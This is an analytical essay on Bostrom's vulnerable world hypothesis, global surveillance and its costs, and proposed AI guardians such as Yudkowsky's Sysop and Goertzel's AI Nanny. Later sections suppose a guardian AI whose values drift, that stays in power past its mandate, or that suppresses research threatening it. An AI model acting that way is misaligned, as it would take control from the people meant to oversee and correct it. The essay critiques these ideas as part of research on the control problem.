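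Bostrom also doubts that changing people's motives would help much against easy mass destruction. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut this risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, a hundred million, or everyone, and he treats each tenfold step as roughly equally likely.

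Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, there are 8,300 of them worldwide. They could succeed in every case that takes up to 8,300 attackers, a range of 3.92 tenfold steps (the base-10 logarithm of 8,300). Halving their number to 4,150 leaves 3.62 steps, so the risk falls by 0.30 ÷ 3.92, or about 8 percent.

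This estimate depends heavily on our not knowing how many attackers a weapon would require. If experts knew that it required 5,000, halving the number of would-be attackers would remove the danger.

Better motives would help more against a first strike because only a few governments would have to change. Bostrom points out that the danger would be much smaller if the rivals felt about each other the way Finland and Sweden do. He is less hopeful about harms that many people cause together. Suppose people will give up 1 percent of their income to avoid contributing to a disaster, and a campaign raises this to 2 percent. The campaign would prevent the disaster only if the harmful activity saves people between 1 and 2 percent of their income.

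### The High-tech Panopticon

A panopticon is a prison in which one guard can see into every cell, a design made famous by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" extends the idea to everyone:

1. Each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound.
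3. AI software works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
4. When something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
5. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
6. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

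People could take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, such as most buildings and vehicles. Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide names and faces until an investigator needed them. Other people and AI systems would watch the officers for abuses. In one variation, 100 randomly chosen citizens would see an anonymized version of a suspicious feed, and the authorities would receive the full version only if at least ten of the citizens thought it needed investigation.

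Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of all the ways a government could use the system. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say or do anything unusual. A world government could be worse still, because if a harmful ideology captured it, no rival state would remain to show a better way.

Bostrom nevertheless sees a reason to build such a system early. Someone might publish instructions for mass destruction online, leaving governments only hours or days to respond, while a reliable Panopticon would take years to build. A government could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", so he suggests a design that would work only if several independent parties gave permission.

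Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that how strong a reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments, although critics have often read the paper as a recommendation.

### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, the whole world could have it for less than 1 percent of world GDP. He does not specify how he measures GDP. For 8.3 billion people, the system would cost about $1.16 trillion a year. By the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025, that is about 1 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $117 trillion) and about 0.6 percent at purchasing power parity (roughly $207 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

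| Yearly cost per person | Share of GDP at market exchange rates | Share of GDP at purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|
| $140 | 0.99% | 0.56% |
| $175 (roughly $140 in 2019, adjusted for American inflation) | 1.24% | 0.70% |

In 2019 the cost would have been about 1.2 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates, so Bostrom was probably using purchasing power parity. That measure understates the cost to poor countries, which buy cameras and chips at world prices. In a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, $140 is 14 percent of output, so richer countries would probably have to pay.

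The $140 price is also an assumption about the future. Bostrom expects the system would save money overall at that price, because it would reduce ordinary crime and the cost of courts, prisons and police.

### False alarms and missed plotters

Plotters are so rare that even a very accurate detector would flag mostly innocent people. If one person in a million is planning an atrocity, a detector that catches 99 percent of plotters and clears 99.9 percent of everyone else would flag about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter it catches.

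| | Plotters | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| In the population | 8,300 | About 8.3 billion |
| Flagged | 8,217 | About 8.3 million |
| Missed or cleared | 83 | About 8.29 billion |

The detector flags about a thousand innocent people for each real plotter. If the police detained them all, they would add 8.3 million people to a world prison population of 11.6 million. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter, which is a tenth of this detector's ratio.

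The Panopticon's officers could check each alarm before anyone went to jail. Suppose that at each check they clear 99 percent of the innocent people and correctly identify 99 percent of the plotters. After one check, about 83,000 innocent people and 8,135 plotters remain under suspicion. After a second, 830 innocent people and 8,053 plotters remain. Careful checking could therefore solve much of the false-alarm problem, provided the officers didn't make the same mistakes as the software. But the officers also let some plotters go at each check, and after two checks the number at large has risen from 83 to 247.

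Checking the alarms would be a large but possible job. If the detector screened everyone once a day, it would produce 8.3 million false alarms daily. About 173,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could review them at ten minutes each. The average innocent person would face a false alarm about once every three years.

The missed plotters are a harder problem. If each could destroy a city, the 83 who were missed could destroy 83 cities. A single missed plotter could kill billions if one person were able to release a virus that deadly. Bostrom assumes that each tenfold step is equally likely. On that assumption, reducing the number of free plotters from 8,300 to 83 cuts the risk only from 3.92 steps to 1.92, or by about half. To miss fewer than one plotter on average, a detector would have to catch about 99.99 percent of them. Nobody could confirm beforehand that it would, because there have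 been too few real plots of this kind to test it on.

Even a correct alarm helps only if someone can act on it in time. Officers have many chances to stop a plotter who needs months to buy equipment and practise, but only a few seconds to stop a man who picks up a kitchen knife during an argument. In the American records, many killings begin with an argument. The tag would record such a killing, but would prevent it only if the certainty of arrest made the man put the knife down.

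### What cameras have done so far

Bostrom expects that a working Panopticon could nearly eliminate many forms of crime. Existing cameras watch people much less closely, so they can't test his prediction directly, but they offer evidence about whether surveillance deters violence.

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 40 years of research on closed-circuit television. The studies compared crime before and after cameras were installed, both in the areas that got them and in areas that did not. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) converted the main results into percentages.

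| Outcome | Evaluations | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | 76 | 10% |
| All crime, British evaluations | 34 | 18% |
| All crime, car parks | 8 | 39% |
| Violent crime | 29 | 4%, not statistically significant |

The cameras' effect on violence could be anything from a slight rise to a fall of more than a tenth. Piza and colleagues recommended using cameras mainly against vehicle and property crime, and together with other measures. A thief who sees a camera can leave the car alone, but someone in a rage may not notice the camera or care.

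One result supports the Panopticon. Cameras that someone watched live reduced crime, while cameras that only recorded had no detectable effect. Until recently, watching every camera would have taken an enormous staff, but AI can do it much more cheaply.

Live monitoring still depends on the police. Gaffney and colleagues describe a 2005 evaluation of 13 English camera projects, which found that control rooms often had no direct line to the police. Operators without one could only ring the emergency number when they saw a crime, and their calls got no priority, so better software would not have helped them.

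China has gone much further, with about 200 million cameras in public places, according to the University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety*. In *Keeping an eye on the villain*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the cameras' effect on crime between 2014 and 2019. Cities with rising crime may buy more cameras, which could distort a simple comparison, so the researchers used the fact that cities with local camera manufacturers tended to install more. This method works only if having a camera factory does not affect crime in some other way, such as by providing jobs. They found that crime fell faster in cities with denser networks, especially crime visible in public. Street cameras can't record a man beating his wife at home, though Bostrom's tag could.

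An earlier version of the paper, by Feng, Ma and colleagues, also linked the cameras to a greater sense of security and to longer working hours, especially for women. This is a benefit if women feel free to travel home after dark. But according to the Oxford summary, cameras made migrants feel safer only if they had strong social ties.

### Facial recognition and protest

The most encouraging evidence on violence comes from *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), which covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. By 2020 police in 54 of them used facial recognition, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Because the cities adopted it at different times, the researchers could compare changes in crime between cities with and without it. They found that facial recognition reduced homicide and felony violence,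 with larger reductions in cities that adopted it early. But a police force that buys new software may also hire more analysts or change tactics at the same time, and this kind of comparison can't easily separate the effects.

Other evidence is weaker. In a University of Chicago thesis, Gao used Milwaukee as a comparison city and found no link between facial recognition and homicide, assault or robbery. One comparison city is too few to outweigh the larger study. London had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per resident on record, and its police commissioner gave facial recognition part of the credit, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. He also credited detective work and action against organized crime, so we can't tell from his statement how much facial recognition contributed.

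The 268-city study found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. But *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, by Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, compared 1,136 American cities in 2016 and found that police arrested more Black people and fewer white people where they used the technology. Both results could be right if the disparity comes mainly from arrests for lesser offences. The 1,136-city study also covers only one year, so it can't easily rule out that cities with larger disparities were more likely to buy the software.

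Governments can use the same technology against peaceful opponents. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that it reduced later unrest. To separate cause from effect, the study used the weather, since more people protest when it is good. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. A government could count this drop in unrest as a success for public safety, though many of the people who stayed at home had never planned to hurt anyone.

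### A robot for every offender

A robot that followed a person everywhere could intervene within seconds. In November 2025, Musk proposed giving convicted offenders a free Tesla Optimus robot instead of sending them to prison. The robot would follow them and stop them committing crimes, but otherwise let them do what they liked. The Independent reports that Musk called this a "more humane form of containment of future crime".

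There is a reasonable case for the idea, because prison does great harm to people who would never have offended again, and it is expensive. The average federal prisoner cost about $44,000 in 2023, according to the US Bureau of Prisons. Electrek's *Elon Musk says let criminals out of prison* values the robot at tens of thousands of dollars, so a robot that did the job could pay for itself within a year or two.

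Watching only offenders also avoids most of the false-alarm problem. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that about 71 percent of people released from American state prisons in 2012 were arrested again within five years. If the detector from the earlier example screened 10,000 released prisoners for those who would be rearrested, it would flag about 7,030 correctly and only about 3 wrongly.

But Electrek points out that, besides detection, the robot would need to follow people anywhere, predict what they are about to do, overpower someone determined to fight, and run all day. In a recent demonstration in Times Square, an Optimus had to stay plugged in while it handed out sweets.

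The system would also have to tell an assault from a rough game or an act of self-defence. If each of the world's 11.6 million prisoners had a robot instead of a cell, and each robot wrongly seized that prisoner once in 10,000 waking hours, there would be about 18,600 wrongful seizures a day, assuming each prisoner was awake for 16 hours. Some of the people seized would be defending themselves against an attacker.

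The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined something similar for the Culture, a rich, spacefaring society run largely by intelligent machines. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a visitor from the Culture explains that a murderer there gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him and makes sure he never murders again. His main punishment is that few people invite him to parties. Musk has named SpaceX landing platforms after ships in the Culture novels.

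Banks could decide that the drones in his novels were reliable, and he usually made them citizens with minds of their own. Optimus is a company's product, and Electrek notes that Musk has described the robots as an "enormous robot army" that he wants to control. Whoever controlled a robot strong enough to restrain a burglar could also use it to restrain a journalist.

Both machines arrive only after someone has committed a crime. Even if they worked perfectly, they would not protect the victims of first offences, so this kind of surveillance could greatly reduce violence but not end it. To protect those victims, everyone would need a robot from childhood.

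### The critics and the replies

Some critics accept that black balls may exist but doubt that surveillance is the best protection. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems might stop an engineered virus, and faster research could bring them sooner. Defenders of Bostrom reply that faster research could also bring the virus sooner. They add that remedies have to be distributed as well as invented, and that a vaccine has to reach nearly everyone, while an attacker has to release a virus only once.

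Defenders also point out that a black ball, by definition, devastates civilization unless the world changes greatly, so a virus that ordinary masks would stop is not a black ball. This is a fair reading of Bostrom, but it means the case for a Panopticon depends on a kind of technology that nobody has yet found.

Surveillance might also create more people who want to destroy civilization. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković names this danger after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims and supporters to similar hatred. If surveillance slowly became totalitarian, it could therefore create more would-be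 destroyers, which would seem to justify still more surveillance.

His main example is fictional, and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. If the Panopticon caught 99 percent of plotters, the number at large would exceed today's only if the system made plotters more than 100 times as common. So the effect probably wouldn't cancel the benefit of a Panopticon that worked this well, but it could easily cancel the benefit of one that caught only half, because the number of plotters would only have to double.

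Ćirković agrees with Bostrom that a Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world, but wants to try other things first. He proposes mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that researchers can see dangerous inventions coming and steer away from them. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car by understanding how the main groups of parts work together, without knowing every part in detail. The comparison is less convincing for inventions that depend on undiscovered science, because the mechanic works on a machine that somebody has already designed.

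Other critics doubt that the people in charge would use the system for its official purpose. Governments often fail to fix simple problems that they have the power to fix. For example, they keep paying wasteful farm subsidies because the farmers who benefit are well organized. A world government might suppress harmless inventions that threatened its position, or develop terrible weapons of its own. People who wanted to cause a catastrophe could also get jobs in the surveillance service and use the system to do it. Bostrom's safeguards address some of this by requiring several independent parties to approve each use, but those parties would have to stay independent for as long as the system existed.

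The system could do harm even if nobody abused it. In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), the legal scholar Neil Richards argued that people need privacy to try out new and unpopular ideas, and that surveillance pushes them towards conventional ones. A society that watched everyone could lose good ideas without noticing.

Nielsen takes the middle position. He describes the Panopticon as offering safety from destruction in return for life under Big Brother, and suspects there are better solutions. But he observes that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency have far more information about most people than the East German secret police ever had, and seem to have done much less harm with it. He wants researchers to find out why, and to design "provably beneficial surveillance" with very strong guarantees that it would stop catastrophes and protect liberty, though he thinks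 a complete mathematical proof is impossible for a real-world system.

Some of the tools needed to watch people while protecting their privacy already exist. An airport scanner lets guards search only the bags that look suspicious. The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum designed a method that lets police find a phone that was near several crime scenes without learning the numbers of everyone else who was nearby. These tools limit what honest officials can see, but a government that wanted to see more could replace the tools. Privacy therefore also depends on whether anyone outside the system can force the government to keep the limits.

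In Detroit, facial recognition contributed to three cases of mistaken identity, and the people affected sued the city. A settlement in 2024 brought stricter rules, and the police used the technology only nine times in 2025, 91 percent less than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The residents could challenge the police because the courts did not answer to the police. Under a worldwide Panopticon, judges would wear tags too, and the officers watching them would know which ones planned to rule against the system.

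## Testing whether a superintelligence could act as guardian

A Panopticon run by people can fail because its officers are slow, mistaken or corrupt. Some writers would instead give the job to a superintelligence that controls the physical world closely enough to block a harmful act as someone attempts it. It could stop a man who picks up a kitchen knife in an argument. It could also prevent first offences, which neither Musk's robots nor Banks's slap-drones would do.

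### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky set out the best-known version in section 5.9 of *Creating Friendly AI*. He imagined that the first successful friendly AI would quickly become superintelligent, develop nanotechnology and turn itself into the operating system of the solar system. Its role would resemble that of a "sysop", or system operator, the person who runs a shared computer. The AI would then sweep the Earth with tiny machines and let people either become uploads, with an equal share of the solar system's matter, or stay on Earth as they were.

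On an ordinary computer, a program needs the operating system's permission to change a file. Under a Sysop, people would need similar permission to act on matter. Yudkowsky's example is a man who hates interference. He could do anything he liked with the matter he controlled, and never notice the Sysop, until he tried to turn some of it into a laser aimed at someone else's house. He would then get an "illegal operation" error. Nobody would need to arrest him, because the laser would never exist. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he used it to argue that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

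Communities might set their own rules on top of the Sysop's, but the Sysop would step in if anyone used those rules to create a mind and abuse it. Yudkowsky also expected it to keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth, so that nobody could torment an AI on a home computer.

He presented the Sysop as a prediction rather than a design goal, as he did in his later mailing-list post. Programmers would build a friendly AI, and he expected it to choose this role because he saw two dangers in a world of many independent powers. If someone showed that these dangers didn't exist, or that a Sysop wouldn't help, he would have no reason to predict one. He treated even the objection that no single entity can be trusted with power as a factual claim. If it was true, a friendly AI would notice and leave people in separate civilizations.

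On a mailing list in March 2001, Jim Fehlinger asked what would happen if the Sysop changed in some unforeseen way over an eternity. Yudkowsky answered that the Sysop would give up the role if it came under enough strain to break the arrangement, and people could leave. That would work if the strain damaged the Sysop's plan or power, but not if it damaged its values, because a Sysop that had stopped caring about people would have no reason to resign. Nearly everything in the scenario depends on the AI being and staying friendly.

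### The aggressor and the evil polis

Yudkowsky drew both dangers from his reading of Egan's *Diaspora*. Egan's uploads live in "polises", communities of perhaps trillions of minds in a computer a few metres across. Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains why being free, immortal and rich made them all peaceful, when a single aggressor is enough to start a war.

Yudkowsky expected that if each new superintelligence founded a polis with its own rules, most of them would be good, and a few would be evil but keep to themselves. But he thought one would eventually be both evil and aggressive, and would absorb everyone in the solar system not already protected by another superintelligence.

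Perfect defences would stop the aggressor, but they would also stop outsiders from rescuing the victims of an evil polis, where rulers create and torture countless minds. The world therefore has a problem whether attack or defence is stronger, though a different one in each case. Yudkowsky thought the balance "could go either way" at the limits of technology. His argument has the advantage of not needing a forecast of that balance, which nobody can make with confidence.

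The chance that at least one power is an aggressor depends on how many powers there are and how likely each is to be one. If there are 100 powers, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

| Chance that each power is an aggressor | 10 powers | 100 powers | 1,000 powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
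| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | Almost certain |

Nobody has evidence for the 1 percent figure or for the figure in any other row. With 100 powers, the risk of meeting an aggressor ranges from negligible to near certain, depending on which row is right.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A few companies might build all the superintelligences with similar methods, and these would tend to share the same faults. In the extreme case, all 100 are copies of one design, so either all are aggressors or none is. The chance of at least one aggressor is then only 1 percent, but if that happens, there are no good powers to resist. The powers would also react to one another. Good ones might inspect newcomers before they grew strong, which would lower the risk. Or a power that meant no harm might strike first because it feared a rival's growth,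 as in Fearon's commitment problem, and this could start a war even if none of the 100 was an aggressor.

A Sysop, like any superintelligence, could turn out badly. The comparison below assumes that the chance of this is the same 1 percent, and that each of the 100 powers protects a hundredth of the population.

| Arrangement | If one aggressor can conquer everyone | If every power can defend itself |
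|---|---|---|
| 100 independent powers | 63% chance that everyone is conquered | 1% of people, on average, live under an evil power |
| One Sysop | 1% chance that everyone lives under an evil power | 1% chance that everyone lives under an evil power |

If attack is stronger than defence, a Sysop is far safer than independent powers. If defence is stronger, the average harm is the same, but a Sysop puts everyone at risk together, like the single shield over 1,000 towns. A Sysop that turned out well could also prevent the evil polises altogether, which independent powers could not do.

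The comparison assumes that the Sysop is about as reliable as an ordinary power. A mind that controls all the matter in the solar system may be much harder to make reliable than one that runs a single community. If the Sysop's chance of going wrong were above 63 percent, people would be safer with the 100 powers, even in the case that favours the Sysop most.

### Rules with no mind behind them

Gordon Worley suggested a guardian without a mind. In Unix operating systems, an account called "root" has power over everything. In Worley's "Unix Scenario", root is not a conscious process, and harmful interactions fail because reality's low-level rules don't permit them.

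In December 2001 Yudkowsky called this psychologically better than his own scenario, because people instinctively distrust powerful minds and tend to imagine a Sysop as a god or a tribal chief. But he found it less plausible, and he thought the distrust was misplaced. He argued that a superintelligence with no wish to boss people around would be as solid a safeguard as a physical impossibility. This is too strong, because a superintelligence, unlike a physical law, depends on the motives its makers managed to give it, and those motives could change.

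Fixed rules are attractive because nobody can get an exception through bribery, threats or persuasion. Computers already use them. For example, a processor can stop one program from writing into another's memory without analysing what either program does. Similar rules could stop an upload's neighbours from erasing or altering it.

Bodies are harder to protect this way, because the physics of an act often doesn't show whether it is harmful. A rule that stopped anything from striking a person at more than five metres a second would block most punches, but it would also prevent diving from a five-metre board, since a diver hits the water at about ten metres a second. It would still allow strangling, which is slow. A surgeon and a murderer may make the same cut with the same knife, so the rules would have to refer to consent to tell them apart. A system that can recognize consent in every situation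 needs most of the understanding that Worley's version was supposed to do without.

Somebody also has to write the guardian's rules. If nobody can change them afterwards, any error is permanent, but anyone who can change them has the power that the design was meant to remove.

### Leitl's estimate of the cost

Eugen Leitl, another contributor to these discussions, doubted that a Sysop would be practical. On 14 May 2002 he called scenarios with a single ruling mind "unphysical", because he expected AI to multiply into a population. He wrote that a "reasonably nice" AI would not be enough, and that the constraints on it would have to be watertight because most of the ways it could develop were unfriendly. A few days later, after Wei Dai suggested discussing how a Sysop should allocate resources, Leitl urged Dai to estimate what running one would require. Yudkowsky joined in and challenged Leitl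 to provide numbers.

Leitl obliged on 20 May. His argument runs as follows:

1. A mature civilization uses every atom and every joule it has, so the Sysop's share comes out of everyone else's.
2. The Sysop must judge each action as it happens. Leitl expected events to move about a million times faster than they do now.
3. Signals take minutes or hours to cross even a moderately large civilization, so a single central judge would be too slow. Each citizen would probably need a "warden" of their own.
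4. Each warden must be smarter than the smartest citizens, or they will outwit it.
5. Some actions do their harm seconds later and some do it years later, and the Sysop can't turn back time. It therefore has to simulate the world to see where each action leads, although the world is too chaotic to predict very far.
6. The wardens have to keep one another up to date, which takes up a considerable part of all communication.

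Leitl didn't see how the Sysop could use much less than 90 percent of all available resources, and he concluded that it would also slow everyone down.

He gave no calculation for the 90 percent figure. It would follow if each warden needed nine times as much computing power as the citizen it watches. The Sysop's share would be 50 percent if a warden needed only as much as the citizen, and 99 percent if it needed 99 times as much. Nobody knows the right ratio, so the estimate is a guess about how much more computing power it takes to watch a mind than to run one.

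Yudkowsky replied that even if the estimate was right, it hardly mattered. He put the solar system's matter at about 10^33 grams, enough for some 10^50 or more computing elements, and asked whether it made much difference if citizens had 10^51 bytes instead of 10^52. It seemed to him "more like 2% overhead than 90% overhead". The 2 percent apparently comes from comparing the exponents, since 51 is about 2 percent less than 52.

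This is a good answer if the concern is the comfort of people now alive. Divided among 8.2 billion people, 10^51 bytes is about 10^41 bytes each. If storing a human mind takes roughly 10^15 bytes, an estimate based on the brain's memory, each person would have room for 10^26 minds. But comparing exponents makes almost any loss look small. Losing 99.9 percent of all resources would reduce 10^51 bytes to 10^48, which would count as an overhead of only about 6 percent. Anyone who cares how many people could eventually live would also disagree with Yudkowsky, because a civilization with a tenth of the resources has room for about a tenth of the minds.

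Yudkowsky also replied that the millionfold speed-up was irrelevant, since the Sysop would speed up along with everyone else. He was right that the Sysop would think faster too, but its signals still couldn't travel faster than light, which takes a little over four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, that would feel like about 475 years. So Leitl's third step still holds. A Sysop spread across the solar system would have to let its distant parts decide alone, and they might reach different decisions.

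His main answer was that the Sysop doesn't need to predict everything. He argued that an action that violates someone else's will should be easy to detect because it requires manipulating that person's private property, so the Sysop can refuse it without simulating the next ten years. He said "it's your own lookout" if you want to do something so subtle that even the Sysop can't tell whether it is good or bad for you.

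Leitl had suggested that the Sysop might shape people's minds so they never wanted to hurt anyone, which he thought would take even more computing. Yudkowsky called this "pure evil" and unnecessary, since the Sysop could just refuse to allow the harmful act. He also argued that people would be freer under a Sysop than in the world he took Leitl to be proposing, where everyone has to seize matter as fast as possible and stay constantly on guard.

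This reply depends mainly on the property test. A lock needs no intelligence to keep out a clever burglar, because it tests only for the key. If the Sysop could check ownership in a similar way, each part of it could act locally with few resources, and the 90 percent figure would be far too high. The resources needed would then depend on how much harm such a test would miss.

### Harms that a property test would miss

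If each person's body counts as their property, a test of this kind would stop most violence in the narrow sense, though other cases are harder. Shooting, stabbing and beating all involve doing something to another person's body. Threats of force would also lose much of their power, because everyone would know the Sysop would block the act.

| Case | Would the test refuse it? | Is it harmful? |
|---|---|---|
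| A man aims a laser at a neighbour's house | Yes | Yes |
| A blackmailer threatens to publish pictures that the victim sent him freely | No | Yes |
| A parent leaves a baby unfed | No | Yes |
| An owner torments a mind on his own computer | Only if the Sysop recognizes it as a mind | Yes |
| A thousand factories each let a little smoke drift over a town | All or none, depending on where the limit is | Yes, together |
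| A stranger drags an unconscious man out of a fire | Yes | No |

The tormented mind is the most awkward case for Yudkowsky, because preventing evil polises was one of his two reasons for having a Sysop. The tormentor owns the computer, so checking ownership would reveal nothing wrong unless the Sysop also looked inside and decided that some of the data was a person with rights. It would have to search everyone's property all the time and decide which computations are conscious, a question philosophers have not settled. Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligence might settle it. He may be right, but the Sysop would then be doing much more than checking ownership.

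The rescue from the fire shows the opposite error. To allow it, the Sysop has to guess what the unconscious man would want. The factories are an example of Leitl's point about delayed consequences, since no single puff of smoke hurts anyone and the illness comes years later. Each further case the Sysop covers requires more of the judgement and prediction that the property test was supposed to make unnecessary, and the resources it needs rise back towards Leitl's estimate.

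People can also use property to harm others. If one person owned all the farmland and refused to sell food, everyone else could starve without any violation, which Galtung would call structural violence. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this in 2001, when he suggested dividing the solar system equally among the people alive at the start and requiring anyone who creates a new mind to give it enough matter and computing power to live on. But people could still sell their shares, gamble them away or be tricked out of them.

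At least one defender of the Sysop accepted that it would not prevent every disaster. In December 2001 Jeff Bone objected on a mailing list that nobody can simulate the world accurately enough to foresee every disaster, and listed exploding stars and accidental black holes among the things a Sysop might fail to prevent. Brian Atkins, who spoke for the Singularity Institute in the exchange, replied that a Sysop "is not about providing perfect safety". He thought preventing 99.999 percent of bad things was a worthy goal, and that preventing even 10 percent would be worthwhile.

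Homicide and organized violence now kill roughly 600,000 people a year. A Sysop that prevented 99.999 percent of those deaths would leave about six, while one that prevented 10 percent would save 60,000 people and leave 540,000 deaths. Either result would be a great benefit, but it would reduce violence rather than eliminate it. As Atkins describes it, the Sysop would not necessarily make violence impossible.

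### A temporary guardian

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI Nanny that would be weaker than a Sysop. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and it would be connected to worldwide surveillance systems and control a huge force of robots. It would be built to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, to prevent technologies that threatened its work, and to avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would not be allowed to change those goals or to quickly make itself much smarter. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

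Goertzel, who describes himself as a rebel who hates bosses, reached this position reluctantly. He argued that nobody can halt technological progress, that progress lets smaller groups do greater damage, and that humans will become less able to watch for that damage. He also thought that permanently banning new technology would be undesirable. He argued that a Nanny should be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably stays friendly while it rewrites itself, and that the 200 years would give people time to work out how to build such a superintelligence. In 2011 he thought a determined effort could produce a Nanny in a couple of decades.

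Goertzel's case depends most on the Nanny being easier to build than a friendly AI. According to the reference entry *nanny ai*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon rejected this, suggesting that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly AI. Goertzel has a reasonable answer to part of this objection, which is that a system that never rewrites itself doesn't have to keep its goals intact through thousands of rewrites. But the Nanny would still need to have the right goals, interpret them sensibly and give up power on time, and its control of a robot army would make any failure more dangerous.

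Goertzel admitted that he had no perfect solution to misinterpretation. He would tell the Nanny to stay open-minded about whether it had misunderstood its goals, but he saw that it could misunderstand that instruction too.

If nobody has learned how to build a safe superintelligence after 200 years, the Nanny must either hand the world over to an unsafe one or stay in power after it was meant to leave. The Nanny could also cause this failure itself, because it is instructed to prevent technologies that might threaten it, and research on a more intelligent AI is an obvious candidate. Goertzel's article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) allows for a Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity forever, which would make it a permanent guardian.

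### A guardian to replace failing states

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, reached a similar conclusion from an argument about government. Like Deudney, Torres thought that technology was spreading destructive power to private groups. Some scholars respond that states should become a little less liberal and watch their citizens more closely. Torres replied that the same technologies are also weakening the state's ability to enforce the law, which this remedy depends on. Torres concluded that the only way out that currently looks plausible is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence, on the basis of a new social contract.

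Hobbes argued that people should obey a ruler who protects them, because life without one would be far worse. Torres's argument has the same form, except that the state can no longer protect people. Its conclusion also goes further than Goertzel's, because people who need a superintelligence to keep order cannot plan to dismiss it after 200 years unless something else has changed.

The claim that states are losing control is only partly convincing. Cheap drones, engineered viruses and AI hacking could help private attackers. But states have also gained new tools, including 200 million public cameras in China, and most of the drones that kill people in Ukraine come from governments. Nobody yet knows whether new technology will help private attackers more than it helps states.

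Even if states are failing, Torres's argument by elimination works only if it considers all the alternatives. Better vaccines, secure computers and safeguards at the laboratories that make dangerous materials might each remove part of the danger without a world ruler. Timing is also a problem for Torres's conclusion, because governments that can no longer keep order are badly placed to supervise a project as dangerous as building a superintelligence. The guardian would have to be finished while states were still strong enough to ensure its builders were careful, which is also when people would feel the least need for it.

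Torres concluded that researchers should prioritize the control problem, which is how to make sure that an AI more intelligent than humans benefits them. This conclusion holds even if one rejects the supersingleton, because a superintelligence built for another purpose would raise the same problem.

### Whether anyone could make a guardian reliable

The idea of AI as protector is still popular. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, traced six lines of argument, from five speakers, to the claim that superintelligent AI would solve the threats to humanity's existence. Some supporters of AI instead promise that it could carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule, which might preserve something of humanity but would not protect anybody from being killed.

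Yudkowsky and Goertzel both argued in their early work that power need not corrupt an artificial guardian. They reasoned that humans abuse power because evolution gave them a tendency to do so, and that an AI would not have evolved in that way. This is a fair reply to the assumption that every powerful mind must behave like a dictator, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to have good motives.

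Leitl had insisted that the builders would need a complete definition of friendliness before they started. Yudkowsky replied that they needed only to point to it unambiguously. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, someone who didn't know whether it was true could still have told an AI to find out. But that question had one answer and a meaning everyone agreed on, whereas people disagree about what is good for them, and there may be no single answer for the AI to find.

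The same problem affects how developers now make AI. Goertzel expected advanced AI to have explicit goals that its designers could write and read. He conceded that turning an AI into a Nanny might be harder if its designers only weakly understood how it worked. Today's leading models are much closer to that harder case. Developers train them by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of goals, and then test how the models behave.

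In May 2026, Anthropic published results suggesting that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended, can generalize well. In December, however, it said that such training "often generalizes poorly". A guardian would need training that carried over to a situation no developer can reproduce in a laboratory, in which it controls everything and nobody can switch it off.

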